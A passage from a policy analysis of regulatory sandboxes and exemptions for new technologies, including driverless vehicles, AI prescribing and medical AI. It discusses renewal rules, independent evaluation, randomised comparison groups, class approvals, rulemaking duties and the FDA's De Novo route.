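None of this gives a reliable renewal rate, because the hazardous materials figure counts requests rather than decisions, and three famous statutes are not a representative sample. A proper test would track a large group of permissions to their end dates and record how many the agency renewed, changed or refused. It would also compare investment under permissions that agencies usually renew with investment under those they often end.

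Until someone does this, how a permission is renewed probably matters more than how long it lasts. If Zoox applied for renewal on time, its exemption would stay in force until NHTSA decided, so a slow decision would extend it by default. This protects the company from the agency's delays but weakens the deadline. A stricter scheme would allow one short extension when a decision is overdue and require a published evaluation before any longer one.

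Regulators can also protect investment by announcing new terms well before they take effect. Ranchordás (2016) discusses "sunrise clauses", which delay the start of particular provisions. A company that has just bought equipment would then have time to use or replace it, without the regulator having to promise that the old terms will last.

### Published evidence and independent evaluators

If a regulator publishes its decisions and data, outsiders can check whether a condition works and suggest a better one. The public reports on Upstart's lending model are modest evidence for this, since some other companies used them to improve their own testing.

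However, a regulator that publishes only the final conditions may spread the terms of the first approvals faster, because newcomers can copy them. It would be better to publish the results as well, along with the alternatives officials considered and why they rejected them.

The usual drawback of disclosure is that it exposes trade secrets, which could deter companies from applying. Regulators can reduce this problem by publishing results and test methods but not source code. Some companies would still object, because a detailed record of failures can hurt their business even if it contains no secrets.

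Officials may also be poor judges of a trial they chose to approve. Allen worries that a regulator that acts as a "cheerleader" for the companies in its sandbox will be reluctant to share what it learns with others. She also reports Sarro's finding that the Canadian regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled a familiar one or had already harmed consumers enough to attract public attention.

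An independent evaluator has less reason to defend an early approval than the agency that granted it. McCray and colleagues use the term "planned adaptation" for programmes that commit to reviewing a policy and systematically gather new evidence for the review. Of the 32 American initiatives they examined, only five qualified. In all five, the people who assessed the evidence worked separately from those who decided whether to change the rule.

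In aviation, the best-known example, the FAA certifies aircraft, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes. Congress made the Board independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners had failed in flight. Critics had accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the Board's advice on how to fix the doors. The Board has since issued over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities have carried out more than 80 percent of them. This shows that separate investigators can influence a regulator without taking over its decisions, though it doesn't prove that independence caused the improvements.

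Independent evaluation needs steady funding. Expert panels used to review American nutrition standards about every five years. After the programme lost its core funding in the 1990s, reviews happened only when enough sponsors agreed to pay. If a company pays for the evaluation of its own product, someone else should choose the evaluator.

Good evaluation can also fail to change the rules. McCray and colleagues found that NHTSA had produced a series of studies on how its past safety rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used the studies to change a rule.

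### Comparison groups and criteria set in advance

Trials of new products often produce weak evidence because they lack a comparison group. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, gives the example of a higher speed limit on selected motorways at weekends. To learn whether it affected traffic or air quality, officials would have to compare those roads with similar ones that kept the old limit. Choosing the roads at random makes the comparison fairer, because the two groups then differ only by chance, apart from the limit.

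The same method could work for Utah's prescribing pilot if the state randomly assigned willing patients to either the AI or their usual way of renewing prescriptions.

The size of such a trial would depend on the outcome being measured. If 60 percent of patients normally keep taking their medicine for a year and the AI raises this to 65 percent, a trial with about 1,500 patients in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. For a rare but serious harm that followed 1 in 800 ordinary renewals and 1 in 400 AI renewals, the trial would need about 19,000 patients in each group. Regulators can reasonably demand a comparison of common outcomes before they expand a pilot, but they will have to keep monitoring for rare ones afterwards.

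The criteria for success should also be set before the results arrive. Otherwise it is easy to emphasise whatever went well. In 2019 the French Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, reviewed two decades of legal experiments. Ranchordás reports that the Council found contradictory objectives and badly chosen samples. Authorities had also extended measures to everyone before evaluating them, and had sometimes used experiments to support decisions they had already made.

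This is good evidence that a legal requirement to experiment is not enough, though it does not show how much sound trials would have improved the resulting laws. Fixed criteria can also become outdated if the software or its use changes. A regulator should be able to change them, but it should publish its reason before it sees the results under the new criteria.

Regulators who use comparison groups also deliberately treat people differently. In 1993 the French Constitutional Council accepted this, provided that the law defined an experiment's nature and scope and how officials would evaluate it. That resolves the legal objection to unequal treatment in France, but regulators in medicine or transport would still need to be confident that neither group faced an unacceptable risk.

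### Opening the field to other companies and designs

An approval that covers every company meeting its conditions avoids most complaints of unequal treatment and keeps the first applicant from getting a long head start. The French financial regulator has criticised sandboxes for dividing similar companies into those given lighter rules, those that applied but were refused, and established firms that must follow every rule.

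The FAA's summary grants to drone companies came close to a class approval. Their first terms were widely used but did not become permanent, perhaps because the companies wanted the most expensive ones dropped. A class approval is riskier when its conditions suit the companies but not the public.

The regulator can also write conditions that require a level of performance instead of particular equipment. Requiring a certain chance of detecting an aircraft at a certain distance lets companies qualify with cameras or microphones, whereas requiring a particular radar favours that radar. Officials often prefer to name the equipment because performance requirements are harder to write and test.

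Testing several designs at once addresses the lack of data on alternatives more directly. In Arthur's model, it would mean giving B some users while switching is still easy. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a model by Robin Cowan in which each trial improves a technology and reveals how good it is. Private companies may then settle on the worse technology, because none has enough reason to pay for trials that help everyone else. A central planner could avoid this by trying both.

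But splitting a small trial makes each part less informative. If the 5,000 vehicles Zoox may build in two years were divided equally among four designs, each would have 1,250. Even if the vehicles were as dangerous as the average human driver, each design would have a 47 percent chance of going a year without a fatal crash. Regulators would need to compare more frequent events, such as injuries or hard braking.

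Countries could also test different designs and share the results, but this is hard to organise. Allen describes an international attempt to let financial companies run trials in several countries at once. Of 38 applications, nine passed the assessment and only two led to live tests, and there has been no second round.

She also argues that policymakers should decide whether a sandbox is appropriate before they discuss its design. Companies that already comply with the law, or claim it doesn't apply to them, don't need to join one, so a regulator learns only about the applicants it admits. She thinks officials could learn much of what they need about AI by talking to developers and offering guidance, without relaxing any rule. A 2019 report she cites, by a United Nations working group and a Cambridge research centre, supports this view for finance. It found that regulators could resolve most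 questions raised by sandbox tests without a live trial, and that almost two-thirds of those interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox needs. This is a good reason to try guidance first, although officials won't learn how patients or drivers behave by talking to developers.

### A duty to start rulemaking

A law could require an agency to open a public rulemaking after a set number of similar approvals. The agency would then have to hear from competitors and the public before the terms of those approvals became too familiar to question.

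American air pollution standards suggest that a duty of this kind can work. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years. McCray and colleagues found that the agency often missed the deadline and began several reviews only after lawsuits led to court orders. But it did complete reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. Its standard for airborne particles first covered total suspended particles, then those smaller than 10 micrometres, and later those smaller than 2.5, as research linked smaller particles to more serious harm. Congress had also paid for much of that research, so these changes were not due to the deadline alone.

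Voluntary promises have a worse record. Six of the 32 initiatives were policy statements that promised reviews every two, three or five years. McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any agency had done these reviews. Agencies had understandable reasons to avoid them, including tight budgets and fear that companies would ignore a rule that might soon change. In the successful programmes, the pressure for review usually came from outside the agency.

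The number of approvals is not always a good trigger. NHTSA has granted only two commercial exemptions for driverless vehicles without human controls, so a duty that began with the tenth approval would not yet apply. The FAA would have passed ten within months in 2014, probably before it had learned much. A trigger also based on the number of vehicles, patients or customers would be harder to avoid and better reflect the stakes.

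The agency should also remain free to reject the terms it has been using. If it has to adapt the rules to an exemption, as Article 40 of the EU's vehicle law requires, the first product gets a strong advantage. Requiring the agency to ask the public whether the exemption should become a rule would be more neutral, but it would take staff away from other work. The agency would also be likely to miss deadlines, as the FAA's long delay with Part 108 shows.

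### Approvals that set no precedent

The easiest safeguard is a sentence stating that an approval sets no precedent. Officials then know that they need not repeat the terms, and other companies have warning not to rely on them.

The clause is unlikely to change much by itself. Upstart used the CFPB's name to advertise its results despite the agency's disclaimers. The clause also cannot remove an agency's duty to explain why it treats similar companies differently. If officials took the clause literally, they could give the first company generous terms and refuse them to everyone else, which would make the approval look even more like a favour.

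It would help more if officials had to justify each important condition again in every new approval. They could reuse a condition from an earlier approval, but they would have to give evidence that it had worked there. This would slow them down, so it makes most sense for a few conditions that strongly affect safety or competition.

### Medical devices and the De Novo route

The US system for medical devices takes the opposite approach and makes the first approval a precedent that other companies can use. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and a new type of device automatically falls into the highest-risk class. Under the De Novo procedure, which Congress created in 1997, a company can ask the agency to put a low- or moderate-risk device in a lower class.

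If the FDA agrees, its order lets the company sell the device and creates a classification for that type of device. For moderate-risk devices, the order includes "special controls" that later products must meet. Makers of those later products can usually take a shorter route to market by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

In April 2018 the FDA used this procedure for IDx-DR, AI software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without needing a specialist to interpret the image. The company had tested it in a trial of 900 people at ten primary care sites. The targets, set in advance, were to detect at least 85 percent of the people with more than mild disease and correctly clear at least 82.5 percent of the others. The software achieved 87.2 and 90.7 percent.

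The special controls require later products of this type to have clinical performance data and a training programme for the people who take the photographs. The maker must also have a protocol describing which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company and the regulator therefore have to consider early on which updates matter, and this addresses the kind of problem that led Upstart to give up its letter. In 2020 the FDA cleared a competing product, EyeArt, by comparing it with IDx-DR.

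In this case the law has the first approval shape the rule, so nobody needs to infer its influence from dates or similar wording. The FDA knows that it is writing terms for a whole type of device, and competitors can read them. This is fairer than an exemption whose conditions spread informally.

However, it does not prevent lock-in. A newcomer has to show that its product is equivalent to an existing one, which rewards similar designs and evidence. The public also has no formal chance to comment before the FDA issues a De Novo order. If the agency later wants to move the device to another class, it must publish a proposal, hold a panel meeting and consider comments. Congress could require a comment period on the special controls after the first approval and before the second. The first company could then start selling without delay, and doctors, patients and competitors could comment before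 its terms applied to anyone else.
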